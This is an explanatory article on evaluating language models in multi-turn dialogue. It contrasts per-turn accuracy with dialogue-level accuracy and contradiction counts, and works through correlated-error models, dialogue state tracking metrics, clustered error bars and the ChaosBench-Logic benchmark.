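# Belief consistency across multi-turn dialogues in language models: why per-turn accuracy overstates reliability

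## What is a belief state in a dialogue, and how is its consistency scored?

Belief consistency is the degree to which a language model's answers in one conversation can all be true together. Accuracy instead measures whether each answer matches the facts.

Four yes/no questions about the Lorenz equations are enough to show how per-turn accuracy differs from consistency. Edward Lorenz published these equations in 1963 as a very simplified model of moving air. The system they describe is chaotic. It is deterministic, because its present state fixes every later state, and it is not random, because no noise enters the equations. It is also sensitive to initial conditions, which means that two almost identical starting points soon lead to very different paths. Suppose a model gives these answers.

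| Turn | Property of the Lorenz system | Model's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chaotic | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | Deterministic | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | Random | Yes | No |
| 4 | Sensitive to initial conditions | Yes | Yes |

A turn is one user message and the model's answer to it. Per-turn accuracy is the share of turns, pooled over all dialogues, that the model answers correctly. Dialogue accuracy is the share of dialogues in which the model answers every turn correctly. This dialogue has a per-turn accuracy of 75%, but it counts as a failure for dialogue accuracy because it contains a wrong answer. A hundred dialogues like it would have a per-turn accuracy of 75% and a dialogue accuracy of 0%.

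The third answer contradicts two of its neighbours, which neither number shows. Under the rules in *ChaosBench-Logic* (Thomas, 2026), a benchmark of questions of this kind, a chaotic system is deterministic and not random, and a random system is not deterministic. "Random" therefore contradicts both "chaotic" and "deterministic", but it is compatible with "sensitive" because no rule connects those two.

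### Keeping a record of commitments

Detecting the contradiction requires a record of what the model has already asserted. A commitment is a claim the model has asserted, or a constraint it has accepted, earlier in the dialogue. The belief state is the set of claims the model is committed to at a given point. In the Lorenz dialogue, the belief state contains two consistent claims after turn 2 and three claims that cannot all be true after turn 3.

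"Belief" here describes a model's behaviour. In *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024) infer a model's beliefs from its inputs and outputs. Following the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, they say a model believes a claim if it consistently outputs that claim, or text that agrees with it, when asked directly. They acknowledge that question answering captures only a narrow range of behaviour, that multiple-choice formats narrow it further, and that consistency on one set of questions may not carry over to another. Determining whether anything stable inside the network lies behind the answers requires other evidence.

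Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, turn the record into a formula. Their model reads a "case file" of premises and then labels a series of statements as entailed by the premises, contradicted by them, or unknown. The belief state after $t$ answers is

$$B_t = \phi(P) \wedge \psi(q_1,a_1) \wedge \dots \wedge \psi(q_t,a_t)$$

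where $\phi(P)$ is the premises written in logic, $\psi(q_i,a_i)$ is the claim to which the answer to question $i$ commits the model, and $\wedge$ means "and". The state is consistent if it is satisfiable, which means that at least one way of assigning true and false makes every part of it hold. A contradiction appears at the turn where a satisfiable state stops being satisfiable. With Thomas's rules as the premises, that is turn 3 of the Lorenz dialogue. An answer of "unknown" adds no claim, so it can never cause a contradiction.

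Other researchers keep the record differently. *SKG-Eval* (2026) stores it as a graph, with entities as nodes and relations between them as edges, and the graph at any turn summarises all factual commitments up to that turn. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Persuasive Dialogue* (2026) uses a running list for each speaker. Claiming or conceding a proposition adds it to the speaker's list, and retracting one removes it. If the model in the Lorenz example said at turn 4 that its answer about randomness had been a mistake, a list that allows retraction would be consistent again, while a formula that only accumulates claims would remain inconsistent. A model restricted to yes/no answers has no way to retract a claim.

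Three kinds of failure need separate names:

- A *contradiction* is a pair of answers in one dialogue that cannot both be true under the stated rules.
- *Drift* is a change in the model's answers to what is in effect the same question, with no new evidence to justify it. Going from "chaotic" to "not chaotic" is drift and also a contradiction. Going from "chaotic" to "I don't know" is drift only.
- A *lost commitment* is an answer that breaks an earlier commitment although the recorded commitments agree with each other. A model planning a trip might accept a limit of three people to a room, keep that limit in its notes, where nothing conflicts with it, and then put four people in one room.

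### Two other things called a belief state

The term "belief state" is older than chat models, and much of the literature uses it in a different sense. In task-oriented dialogue systems, which book tables and hotel rooms, it means the program's estimate of what the *user* wants. *The Second Dialog State Tracking Challenge* (Henderson, Thomson and Williams, 2014) describes a competition for such programs, called trackers, on telephone calls about restaurants. After each turn, a tracker had to output a probability distribution over what the caller might want, such as the type of food, the area and the price range. Probabilities made sense because the speech recognisers had word error rates above 20%. Callers could also change their minds, say from Chinese food to Italian, and did so in about 40% of the calls. A tracker that still reports "Chinese" after the change is wrong about the caller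 but has not contradicted itself. The caller's change of mind is not a contradiction in any sense that matters here either.

Those older systems stored the belief state explicitly and updated it before searching the database. Dokme and Heck (2026) point out in *Lost with a Map* that a general-purpose language model acts directly from the dialogue history. Its belief state isn't displayed, so anyone who wants to inspect it has to reconstruct it.

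The phrase can also refer to other people's beliefs that a model has to track. *LLMs and their Limited Theory of Mind* (2025) concerns dialogues in which a "director" guides a "searcher" around a set of rooms. If the searcher believes that a green box is in room 3 and the director believes it is in room 2, the paper calls this a "belief contradiction". The contradiction is between two people, so a model that reports both beliefs accurately is still consistent.

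From here on, the belief state is the model's own set of commitments unless the text says otherwise.

### Correct and consistent

An answer can be right or wrong, and it can agree or conflict with what the model has already asserted. All four combinations occur, even with the Lorenz system alone.

| | Agrees with earlier commitments | Conflicts with earlier commitments |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | "Deterministic", after "chaotic" | "Deterministic", after "random" |
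| **Wrong answer** | "Not chaotic", after "sensitive" | "Random", after "chaotic" |

Consistency is a poor goal on its own because a model can lose points for correcting itself. Suppose a model wrongly calls a system random and later correctly calls it deterministic. The two answers conflict, so a score that measures only consistency penalises the correction. The model would have avoided the penalty by repeating its mistake.

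A model that calls the Lorenz system sensitive and then says it is not chaotic is wrong but does not contradict itself, because Thomas included the rule that chaos implies sensitivity and deliberately left out the converse. Suppose the only error in one dialogue is calling the system random, and the only error in another is calling it not chaotic. Both dialogues have a per-turn accuracy of 75% and both fail on dialogue accuracy, but only the first contains a contradiction. Thomas therefore checks for contradictions separately from counting right answers.

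A model can even be wrong at every turn and still be consistent. Suppose it answers that the Lorenz system is not chaotic, not deterministic, random, and not sensitive to initial conditions. All four answers are false, but no rule forbids the combination, which would describe a noise process quite well.

Answers can contradict each other only if a rule connects their questions. If a dialogue includes questions about whether the Lorenz system is random and what the capitals of three countries are, one wrong answer cannot contradict the others. A model can therefore have low dialogue accuracy on a benchmark of unrelated questions without contradicting itself.

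If the answer key is consistent, a dialogue with every answer right contains no contradiction. Any dialogue with a contradiction therefore has at least one wrong answer and fails on dialogue accuracy. Dialogue accuracy thus sets a maximum for the number of contradictory dialogues but no minimum. If a model gets 70% of dialogues completely right, at most 30% contain a contradiction, and possibly none do.

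Researchers have to measure contradictions directly. Ward and colleagues did this with triples of statements such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings". A model that accepts the first two and rejects the third is incoherent, however accurate it is over the whole data set. The coherence score counts only the triples for which the model accepts the first two statements, because otherwise it isn't committed to the third.

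Salla and colleagues report both accuracy and consistency on bundles of about five questions each. In their main comparison, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, answering without written-out reasoning, labelled 80% of statements correctly, and its final belief state was consistent in 56% of bundles. The model saw the case file with each question but not its own earlier answers, so these inconsistencies cannot be the result of a long dialogue confusing it. For the same reason, the test hardly counts as "multi-turn interaction" in the sense used by Li, Shen and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Single-Turn*, which reserves the term for exchanges where behaviour at one turn depends on earlier turns and can affect later ones.

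The 56% includes both answers that conflict with each other and answers that conflict with the case file, because the formula counts the premises as part of the belief state. If the file proves that a meeting fits in a room and the model answers that it does not, the state is inconsistent after that single answer. Any consistency score therefore depends on which premises the scorer includes. In the Lorenz example, four false answers could be consistent because the premises are general rules and contain no facts about the Lorenz system.

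### Where all-or-nothing scoring came from

Strict scores of this kind began with systems that track a user's goals. The organisers of the 2014 challenge calculated 815 metrics for each tracker and advised entrants to concentrate on nine. One of the nine, known as joint goal accuracy, became the field's standard measure. It is the share of turns at which the tracker's whole record of the user's goals exactly matches the correct record, so a single wrong entry makes the turn wrong. It is usually reported with slot accuracy, which scores each entry, or slot, separately.

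*Towards Fair Evaluation of Dialogue State Tracking* (Dey, Kummara and Desarkar, 2022) works through a six-turn hotel-booking dialogue. The tracker's record is correct at the first two turns. At the third, the answer key includes the hotel's area and star rating among the user's goals, but the tracker has neither. Because the record is cumulative, both entries are still missing at every later turn. Only two of the six turns match, so joint goal accuracy is 33.33%. Slot accuracy is 94.44%, because it also counts the slots that the tracker correctly leaves empty, which are most of the 30 possible slots.

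Slot accuracy overstates a tracker's performance. Dey and colleagues calculate that a tracker that predicts nothing would get a slot accuracy of about 81% on MultiWOZ 2.1, a widely used collection of booking dialogues. Joint goal accuracy understates performance because it counts one early miss again at each later turn. The early miss may not be the tracker's fault. In the hotel dialogue, the system brought up the area and the stars, and Dey and colleagues class the area entry as a labelling inconsistency. Under any all-or-nothing score, one bad label is enough to fail a whole unit.

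The gap between strict and lenient scores is large across the field. In the original *MultiWOZ* paper (2018), the baseline tracker reached 89.7% overall accuracy and 80.9% joint goal accuracy on restaurant dialogues. The gap is much wider on the full range of topics. In *Mismatch between Multi-turn Dialogue and its Evaluation Metric in Dialogue State Tracking*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2022) re-ran ten trackers on MultiWOZ 2.1 and found slot accuracies between 96.5% and 97.6%, with joint goal accuracies between 47% and 61%. One of these trackers ended 642 of the 999 test dialogues with a wrong record, and its first error in those dialogues mostly came near the beginning. Researchers still report both metrics, as in *Dynamic Knowledge Fusion for Multi-Domain Dialogue State Tracking* (2026).

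Joint goal accuracy is strict within each turn but averages over turns. *QuAC* (Choi, He and colleagues, 2018) also scores the whole dialogue as one unit, for question answering. Its data set has about 14,000 dialogues, with an average of seven questions each. One crowd worker asks about a section of a Wikipedia article without seeing it, and another answers by selecting passages from it. Because many questions have several acceptable answers, an answer passes if its word overlap with the reference answers is at least as high as an average person's. HEQ-Q, short for "human equivalence score" by question, is the share of questions that pass. HEQ-D is the share of dialogues in which every question passes.

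On the test set, a baseline that took the two previous questions and answers into account passed 54.8% of questions and 4.0% of dialogues. The gap persisted in later models. *A Survey of Document Grounded Dialogue Systems (DGDS)* (2020) reports that by late November 2019 the best single model on the public leaderboard had reached 69.8% of questions and 12.1% of dialogues. Dialogue scores are lower partly because each dialogue has many chances to fail. The size of this effect can be calculated, and it depends on whether errors cluster in the same dialogues.

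The model's own earlier mistakes can't explain the QuAC gap, because at each question it received the correct answers to the earlier ones, whatever it had answered itself. This is a reference context. In an own-answer context, the model is given its own earlier answers, right or wrong, so one mistake can lead to the next. The QuAC baselines' scores still fell as the dialogues went on, while agreement between human annotators held steady. This drop may be partly due to the questions, which became more specific and more often unanswerable towards the end.

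HEQ-D also doesn't measure contradiction. The questions in a QuAC dialogue come in the order a curious reader might ask them, and no set of rules links their answers. If a model names the wrong film for Daffy Duck's first appearance and then describes his lisp correctly, the dialogue fails even though the model's answers don't contradict each other.

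## How does a score change when every turn must be right?

Suppose a model answers 92% of turns correctly, and its chance of an error at one turn does not depend on what happened at the others. Errors of this kind are independent. The model gets two turns in a row right with probability 0.92 × 0.92, or about 0.85. Every further turn multiplies that by 0.92 again, which leaves 0.66 after five turns. For a per-turn accuracy of $p$ and dialogues of $T$ turns, dialogue accuracy $D$ is

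$$D = p^T$$

A third of five-turn dialogues therefore fail, even though the calculation assumes that conversation has no effect on accuracy. Someone who asked the same model five unrelated questions in five separate chats would get five right answers just as often. Low dialogue accuracy alone is not evidence that a model gets worse in conversation.

Because each turn multiplies the score by the same factor, the score falls exponentially with the number of turns. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) shows that with a per-turn error rate of $\varepsilon = 1-p$, the chance of getting all $T$ turns right is at most $e^{-\varepsilon T}$. For an 8% error rate over five turns, the bound is 0.67, close to the exact 0.66. A model with that error rate gets 43% of ten-turn dialogues and 19% of twenty-turn dialogues completely right.

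By the same formula, a developer who wants 95% of ten-turn dialogues to be error-free needs a per-turn accuracy of $0.95^{1/10}$, or about 99.5%. That allows one error in roughly 200 turns, while a model at 92% makes one in every 12 or 13.

### After the first error

Real errors need not be independent. An exact formula that does not assume independence is

$$D = q_1 \times q_2 \times \dots \times q_T$$

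where $q_t$ is the probability that turn $t$ is right given that every earlier turn was right. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, apply this identity to agents that work through a task in steps. It is the chain rule of probability. A share $q_1$ of dialogues gets past the first turn, a share $q_2$ of those gets past the second, and so on. A dialogue drops out of the count at its first error, and nothing the model answers afterwards can change $D$.

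This matters for dialogues in which one mistake leads to the next. Two numbers describe the simplest case. The after-correct error rate is the chance of a wrong turn given that the turn before it was correct, and the after-wrong error rate is the chance of a wrong turn given that the turn before it was wrong. If only the previous turn matters, the dialogue is a two-state Markov chain. Suppose the after-wrong error rate is 0.4 and the overall error rate is 0.08 at every turn. The after-correct error rate $a$ then has to satisfy

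$$0.08 = 0.92\,a + 0.08 \times 0.4$$

so $a$ is about 0.052. Dialogue accuracy over five turns is $0.92 \times 0.948^4$, or about 0.74.

The after-wrong error rate does not appear in that product. Suppose it rises to 0.9, so that the model hardly ever recovers from a mistake, while first-turn accuracy and the after-correct error rate stay the same. Dialogue accuracy is still 0.74, but per-turn accuracy drops from 92% to 85% because the dialogues that had already failed now contain more errors. Applying $p^T$ to the new per-turn accuracy would give a dialogue accuracy of 0.44, which is far too low.

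### Where the errors fall

A set of 100 five-turn dialogues with a per-turn accuracy of 92% has 40 errors in 500 turns. Dialogue accuracy, the share of dialogues without errors, depends only on how many dialogues contain those 40 errors. It is lowest, at 60%, when each error falls in a different dialogue, and highest, at 92%, when the errors fill eight dialogues completely. *Odds Law* (2026) proves the general rule that when every stage of a process must be right, the chance of complete success is at least 1 minus the sum of the stages' error rates and at most the accuracy of the weakest stage.

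If errors are independent across turns, the score is 0.66, which is near the bottom of the possible range. Dependence between errors can lower the score by at most 6 points but can raise it by up to 26. The lower bound also means that the target of 99.5% per turn hardly relies on independence. Ten error rates of 0.5% add up to 5%, so at least 95% of ten-turn dialogues have no errors, however the errors are distributed.

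Errors can cluster without any mistake causing another, simply because some dialogues are harder. Suppose each dialogue has its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution (a flexible family of distributions over the numbers between 0 and 1), and errors within a dialogue are independent once that accuracy is fixed. This is the beta-binomial model. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026), which uses it for correlated votes among several answers to one question, gives the two parameters of the distribution in terms of the average accuracy $p$ and the correlation $c$ between any two answers:

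$$\alpha = \frac{p(1-c)}{c}, \qquad \beta = \frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{c}$$

With $p = 0.92$ and a within-dialogue correlation of 0.2, $\alpha$ is 3.68 and $\beta$ is 0.32. The chance of five right answers is

$$D = \frac{3.68}{4} \times \frac{4.68}{5} \times \frac{5.68}{6} \times \frac{6.68}{7} \times \frac{7.68}{8} \approx 0.75$$

These five fractions are $q_1$ to $q_5$. They rise from 0.92 to 0.96 because each right answer makes it more likely that the dialogue is one of the easier ones, not because the model improves as it goes.

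| How the errors fall, at 92% per turn | D, 5 turns | D, 10 turns | D, 20 turns | Errors per failed 5-turn dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As evenly as possible | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Independently | 0.66 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 1.2 |
| A wrong turn makes the next one riskier (after-wrong error rate 0.4) | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
| Some dialogues are harder (correlation 0.2) | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.54 | 1.6 |
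| All in the same dialogues | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 5.0 |

The Markov and beta-binomial cases give nearly the same score at five turns but very different scores at twenty. In the Markov case, a model that has made no errors so far has a 5.2% chance of making one at the next turn, however long the dialogue has run. In the beta-binomial case, that chance keeps shrinking because most of the hard dialogues have already failed. We therefore can't predict a score on long dialogues from a score on short ones unless we know why the errors cluster.

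### A result that is easy to get backwards

In both cases, clustering raises dialogue accuracy above $p^T$ at the same per-turn accuracy. The number of errors is fixed, so if fewer dialogues fail, the failed ones contain more errors on average.

When errors are positively correlated, a fully correct run can be more likely than if they were independent, though some papers state the opposite. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) correctly calculates that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but then concludes that complete success becomes rarer than under independence, and gives an upper limit for its probability. For five perfectly correlated steps with an 8% error rate, the paper's formula gives a limit of 0.32. The true probability is 0.92, because the steps are either all right or all wrong. With the average unchanged, the larger variance here means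 more runs with many errors and also more runs with none. Khanal and colleagues did find that success fell faster on longer tasks than independence predicts, but positive correlation of this sort can't explain that. Longer tasks may just have harder steps.

*Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) contains a milder version of the mistake. It warns that the chance of a fully correct output can be lower than $p^n$ when one wrong assumption produces a cascade of errors. A cascade lowers $p$ but not the chance of a fully correct output, because it starts after the first error, when the output has already failed.

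When every turn must be right, positively correlated errors give a higher dialogue score than independent errors would at the same per-turn accuracy. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026) shows that positive dependence helps a system in which every part must work and hurts one that fails only when all its backups fail. For two parts that must both work, the gain over independence is exactly the covariance of their successes. The intuition that correlated errors are dangerous comes from systems with backups, where it is correct. If two reviewers each miss 8% of faults, 0.6% of faults get past both when their misses are independent, and 2.1% do when their misses have a correlation of 0.2.

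Positive correlation between errors on every pair of turns is not enough to count as clustering here, because it can still leave fewer error-free dialogues than independence would. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) gives a counterexample in which all pairs of step errors are positively correlated, yet the chance of failure is 0.96, compared with 0.875 under independence. The same figures arise if three turns are each wrong half the time, and 4% of dialogues have no errors, 67% have one, 4% have two and 25% have three. The dialogues with three errors make any two turns wrong together slightly more often than chance, but 96% of dialogues contain at least one error.

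A condition that does guarantee a score of at least $p^T$, when all turns have the same accuracy $p$, is that a clean record never makes the next turn less likely to be right. Lin and colleagues give the size of the effect. If $R$ is the share of dialogues still clean before a turn, and $\rho$ is the correlation between having a clean record and getting that turn right, then

$$q - p = \rho\,\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\frac{1-R}{R}}$$

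With $p = 0.92$ and $\rho = 0.2$, the difference is 1.6 percentage points when 92% of dialogues are still error-free, and 5.4 points when half are. So the same correlation changes the score more late in a long dialogue than early in a short one.

Repeated attempts at one task show how far off $p^T$ can be. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds at all $k$ attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. On its retail tasks, GPT-4o succeeded about 61% of the time on a single attempt and about 25% of the time on all eight. If attempts were independent, with a 61% chance of success each, the figure for all eight would be about 2%. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) ran 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks. Claude Opus 5 succeeded at 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of tasks on all 20, while independence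 would predict 0.03%. A beta-binomial model would need a correlation of roughly 0.76 between attempts to match the 47.5%. However, the turns of a dialogue usually have less in common than repeated attempts at the same task.

### Scores below $p^T$

Accuracy that varies from turn to turn lowers the score. If errors are independent but the turns have different accuracies $p_1, \dots, p_T$, dialogue accuracy is their product, and a product of positive numbers with a fixed average is largest when they are all equal. So

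$$p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T \le \left(\frac{p_1 + p_2 + \dots + p_T}{T}\right)^T$$

If a model's accuracy falls from 98% to 86% over five turns, in steps of three points, its average is 92% and its dialogue accuracy is 0.656. A constant 92% gives 0.659, so a steady 12-point decline barely changes the dialogue score when the average stays the same. Only a very uneven pattern changes it much. If four turns are always right and the last is right 60% of the time, the average is still 92%, but dialogue accuracy is 0.60, the lowest possible for that average. Dialogue accuracy is also the same whether those per-turn accuracies rise or fall, because the order doesn't affect their product. Finding out whether a model gets worse during a dialogue therefore requires looking at accuracy turn by turn.

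Errors that spread across dialogues more evenly than chance also lower the score. Suppose every dialogue contains four easy questions that the model always gets right and one hard question, at a random position, that it gets right 60% of the time. Accuracy is then the same at every position, 92%, but no dialogue can have more than one error, so dialogue accuracy is again 0.60. This can happen in practice because benchmark writers often balance their dialogues. Thomas, for example, deliberately mixed easy questions with follow-ups that depend on the logical rules. A benchmark may well combine such differences in difficulty within dialogues, which lower the score, with differences between dialogues, which raise it.

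### Dialogues of different lengths

Many benchmarks mix short and long dialogues, and putting the average length into $p^T$ gives too low a prediction. Suppose half the dialogues have two turns and half have twenty, with independent errors and 92% accuracy on every turn. The expected dialogue accuracy is the average of 0.85 and 0.19, or 0.52. The average length is 11 turns, which gives a prediction of $0.92^{11}$, or 0.40. The gap is small when lengths are similar. For an even mix of three-turn and six-turn dialogues, the expected accuracy is 0.693 and the prediction from the average length is 0.687.

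Pooling turns can cause a larger distortion, because per-turn accuracy gives a six-turn dialogue twice the weight of a three-turn one, while dialogue accuracy weights them equally. Suppose the model is right at 98% of turns in the short dialogues and 89% in the long ones. Its pooled accuracy is 92%, and its dialogue accuracy is 0.72. If the short dialogues are harder, with 86% of turns right against 95% in the long ones, pooled accuracy is still 92% but dialogue accuracy is 0.69. Errors are independent within every dialogue in both examples. An analyst who compared 0.72 with $0.92^{4.5}$ would see apparent clustering and might suspect that mistakes were causing more mistakes, when the gap arose only because the long dialogues were harder.

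When dialogues differ in length, dialogue accuracy can even exceed per-turn accuracy. Suppose 50 dialogues have three turns each and 50 have six, for a total of 450 turns. A per-turn accuracy of 92% means 36 errors. If those errors are all the turns in six of the longer dialogues, the other 94 dialogues have no errors, and dialogue accuracy is 94%. A fair prediction of dialogue accuracy takes the per-turn accuracy for each dialogue length, raises it to the power of that length, and averages the results over all dialogues.

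### Objections to the strict score

Because dialogue accuracy depends on length, a score of 75% on five-turn dialogues can't be compared directly with one of 64% on ten-turn dialogues. Researchers can report a separate score for each length, or convert a score to $D^{1/T}$, the constant per-turn accuracy that would produce it. For 75% over five turns, that is 94.4%. The conversion removes the effect of length completely only if the chance of a first error is the same at every turn. In the beta-binomial example, the converted figure rises from 94.4% for five turns to 95.7% for ten, although the model and the kind of dialogue are the same. The score should still depend partly on length, because a person has more chances to receive a wrong answer in a longer conversation.

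Another complaint is that a dialogue with one error in twenty turns scores the same as one with nothing right. For some purposes that is correct. A customer whose hotel booking has the right city, dates and price but the wrong number of beds still has the wrong booking. Requiring every turn to be right also removes most of the credit for guessing. A model that guesses at random on yes/no questions gets half of its turns right but only 3% of five-turn dialogues. Where partial success has value, a score can include it. Khanal and colleagues divide each task into three to six weighted parts. For repairing a slow database query, finding the cause earns 0.25, a fix that reduces the number of queries earns 0.35, and keeping the data intact and passing the tests earn 0.20 each.

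For dialogues of equal length there is a simpler remedy, which is to publish per-turn accuracy next to dialogue accuracy. Together they give the average number of errors in a failed dialogue:

$$\frac{T(1-p)}{1-D}$$

If a model gets 92% of turns right and all five turns right in 66% of dialogues, its failed dialogues contain 1.2 errors on average. If it gets all five right in 80% of dialogues at the same per-turn accuracy, the average is 2.0. Readers who have both scores can therefore distinguish isolated errors from repeated errors within a dialogue.

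Label errors are a more serious problem. If 2% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, and the errors are scattered independently, a perfect model matches every label in $0.98^5$, or about 90%, of five-turn dialogues and 82% of ten-turn dialogues. On yes/no questions, a model with a true per-turn accuracy of 92% would score about 90%, even though some of its wrong answers would match wrong labels. Its five-turn dialogue accuracy would drop from 66% to 60%. If the wrong labels are concentrated in a few dialogues, the effect is smaller, and a perfect model can score as high as 98%.

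The ceiling that label errors put on the score matters much more for a model that fails a twentieth of its dialogues than for one that fails a third. If more than about 0.5% of the labels in an answer key are wrong, nobody can use it to confirm that a model gets 95% of ten-turn dialogues right. Better models leave fewer failed dialogues to check by hand. Checking only the failures finds the wrong labels that caused a dialogue to be marked as failed, but it can miss wrong labels that the model happened to match.

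### Partial credit in dialogue state tracking

Researchers who study how dialogue systems track users' goals have looked for a metric between joint goal accuracy, which is strict because it counts an early mistake again at later turns, and slot accuracy, which is lenient because it gives credit for empty slots.

Kim and colleagues propose relative slot accuracy, which ignores slots that appear in neither the predicted record nor the correct one:

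$$\text{relative slot accuracy} = \frac{N - M - W}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of different slots in the two records together, $M$ is the number of correct entries that the tracker missed or got wrong, and $W$ is the number of slots it filled that should have been empty. Suppose a user wants an Indian restaurant in the centre for two people, and a tracker records the centre, Chinese food, and an unrequested tourist attraction in the centre. Then $N = 4$, $M = 2$ because the food is wrong and the number of people is missing, and $W = 1$ because of the attraction, so the score is 1/4. A tracker that adds two more invented entries gets 1/6. Average goal accuracy, an older score that measures only the share of correct entries recovered, gives both trackers 1/3.

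The choice of score can change which tracker looks best. Of the ten trackers that Kim and colleagues re-ran, TripPy had the highest joint goal accuracy, at 61.3%, but the third-lowest relative slot accuracy, at 84.3%. SOM-DST had a lower joint goal accuracy, 52.4%, but a higher relative slot accuracy, 87.0%. The order reversed because TripPy made more errors in total but in fewer turns. The joint goal and slot accuracies imply that it averaged about 2.3 wrong entries per wrong turn, against 1.7 for SOM-DST. For a given number of errors, an all-or-nothing score is higher when the errors are clustered, whether it applies to the entries in a record or to the turns in a dialogue.

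Dey and colleagues keep the strict comparison but forgive old mistakes. Under their flexible goal accuracy, a turn whose record matches completely scores 1, and a turn at which the tracker makes a new mistake scores 0. If the tracker handles the current turn correctly and the record is wrong only because of an earlier error, the turn scores

$$1 - e^{-\lambda x}$$

where $x$ is the number of turns since the last new mistake and $\lambda$ sets how quickly the score forgives. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives joint goal accuracy again, and a very large $\lambda$ leaves only the tracker's performance on each turn by itself. A value of 0.5 forgives about 95% of a mistake after six turns. With that value, the six turns of the hotel-booking dialogue, which has a joint goal accuracy of 33%, score 1, 1, 0, 0.39, 0 and 0.39, for an average of 46%.

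It is uncertain whether this is closer to what users care about. Dey and colleagues asked 11 people whether they were satisfied with a tracker's performance in 100 conversations. Their answers correlated at 0.37 with flexible goal accuracy and 0.33 with joint goal accuracy, a difference that could easily be chance with so few conversations. Users evidently care about something neither score captures well.

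Both proposals address a problem that question-answering dialogues mostly don't have. When each turn has its own question and answer, an earlier mistake doesn't automatically make a later answer wrong, and per-turn accuracy already gives partial credit. A dialogue resembles state tracking when a model wrongly calls a system random and then says, consistently, that it is not deterministic. The second answer is wrong because of the first. Anyone designing a more forgiving score would have to decide whether being consistent with a mistake deserves credit.

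### Error bars

Every score so far is an estimate from a limited number of dialogues. The usual way to calculate its uncertainty treats each turn as an independent sample, but turns in the same dialogue are not independent if their errors cluster. In the extreme case, where the answers in each dialogue are either all right or all wrong, asking four more questions after the first adds no information about the model.

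Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, brought the standard correction from the social sciences to language-model evaluation. Let $s_{i,d}$ be the score of turn $i$ in dialogue $d$, $\bar{s}$ the average score, $n$ the total number of turns, and SE the ordinary standard error, which measures how much the average would vary from one sample to another. The clustered standard error is

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{d}\sum_{i}\sum_{j \neq i}(s_{i,d}-\bar{s})(s_{j,d}-\bar{s})}$$

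The sum covers every pair of turns in the same dialogue. A pair adds to the uncertainty if both turns are right or both are wrong, and reduces it if only one is right. When turns are unrelated, these contributions roughly cancel.

The correction can be large. In Miller's calculations for Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. It was only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller lists QuAC, the collection of dialogues about Wikipedia articles, among the benchmarks that need the correction.

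*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, uses a shortcut from survey sampling called the design effect. When every dialogue has $T$ turns, clustering multiplies the variance of the average by $1 + c(T-1)$, where $c$ is the correlation between turns in the same dialogue. For 100 five-turn dialogues with 92% accuracy and a correlation of 0.2, the multiplier is 1.8. The 500 turns then provide as much information about per-turn accuracy as 278 independent turns, and the 95% margin of error grows from 2.4 to 3.2 percentage points.

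Other methods serve the same purpose as Miller's correction. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) shows that a regression model with a random term for each cluster reproduces that correction when the correlation is the same in every cluster. In their test of business tasks, Li and colleagues randomly resampled whole tasks, keeping all 20 attempts at each task together. The same procedure works for dialogues.

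None of these corrections makes a very small benchmark reliable. The usual rule of thumb, which *GYROval* also reports, is to have about 50 clusters. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested intervals on simulated data with a known true accuracy. With 100 independent questions, 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and clustered intervals also contained it too rarely when data were scarce. If a model gets everything right, the ordinary formula gives an interval of zero width. For clustered questions, Bowyer and colleagues recommend a Bayesian version of the beta-binomial model, which gives each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a beta distribution.

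Dialogue accuracy needs no correction for multiple turns, since each dialogue contributes one result, but a precise estimate requires many dialogues. If 75 out of 100 are completely right, the Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for simple proportions, runs from 66% to 82%. Two models whose dialogue accuracies differ by five points on such a benchmark may therefore be equally good. Comparing them dialogue by dialogue helps, because the same dialogues tend to be hard for both, and Miller gives a paired version of his formula for this.

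100 dialogues are enough to distinguish clustered errors from independent ones, even though the interval reaches down to the 66% that independent errors would give, because the total number of errors is known. If the 40 errors are repeatedly scattered at random over the 500 turns, the number of dialogues without errors will average about 66, with a standard deviation of only about 2. A count of 75 would be far outside the range expected by chance. If some turn positions are harder than others, the shuffling should move errors only between dialogues and keep each at its original turn position. Otherwise, the test will confuse a difficult fifth turn with a difficult dialogue.

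## What did the ChaosBench-Logic experiment show?

Thomas gave four language models 621 questions about dynamical systems, which change over time according to a rule. When asked directly, the models answered 91.6% to 94.0% of the questions correctly, but they got every turn right in only 67% to 76% of the dialogues. Thomas concluded that models make correct individual judgments but "struggle to maintain a consistent global world model". The data don't support such a strong conclusion, because independent errors would produce nearly the same dialogue scores and Thomas did not publish a count of contradictions.

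### Eleven properties and the rules between them

The benchmark labels each of 30 systems yes or no on 11 properties. Chaos suits a test of consistency because its terms have exact definitions. Ambiguity can often explain conflicting answers in everyday conversation, but a model that calls a system chaotic and not deterministic has contradicted itself, because chaotic systems are deterministic by definition.

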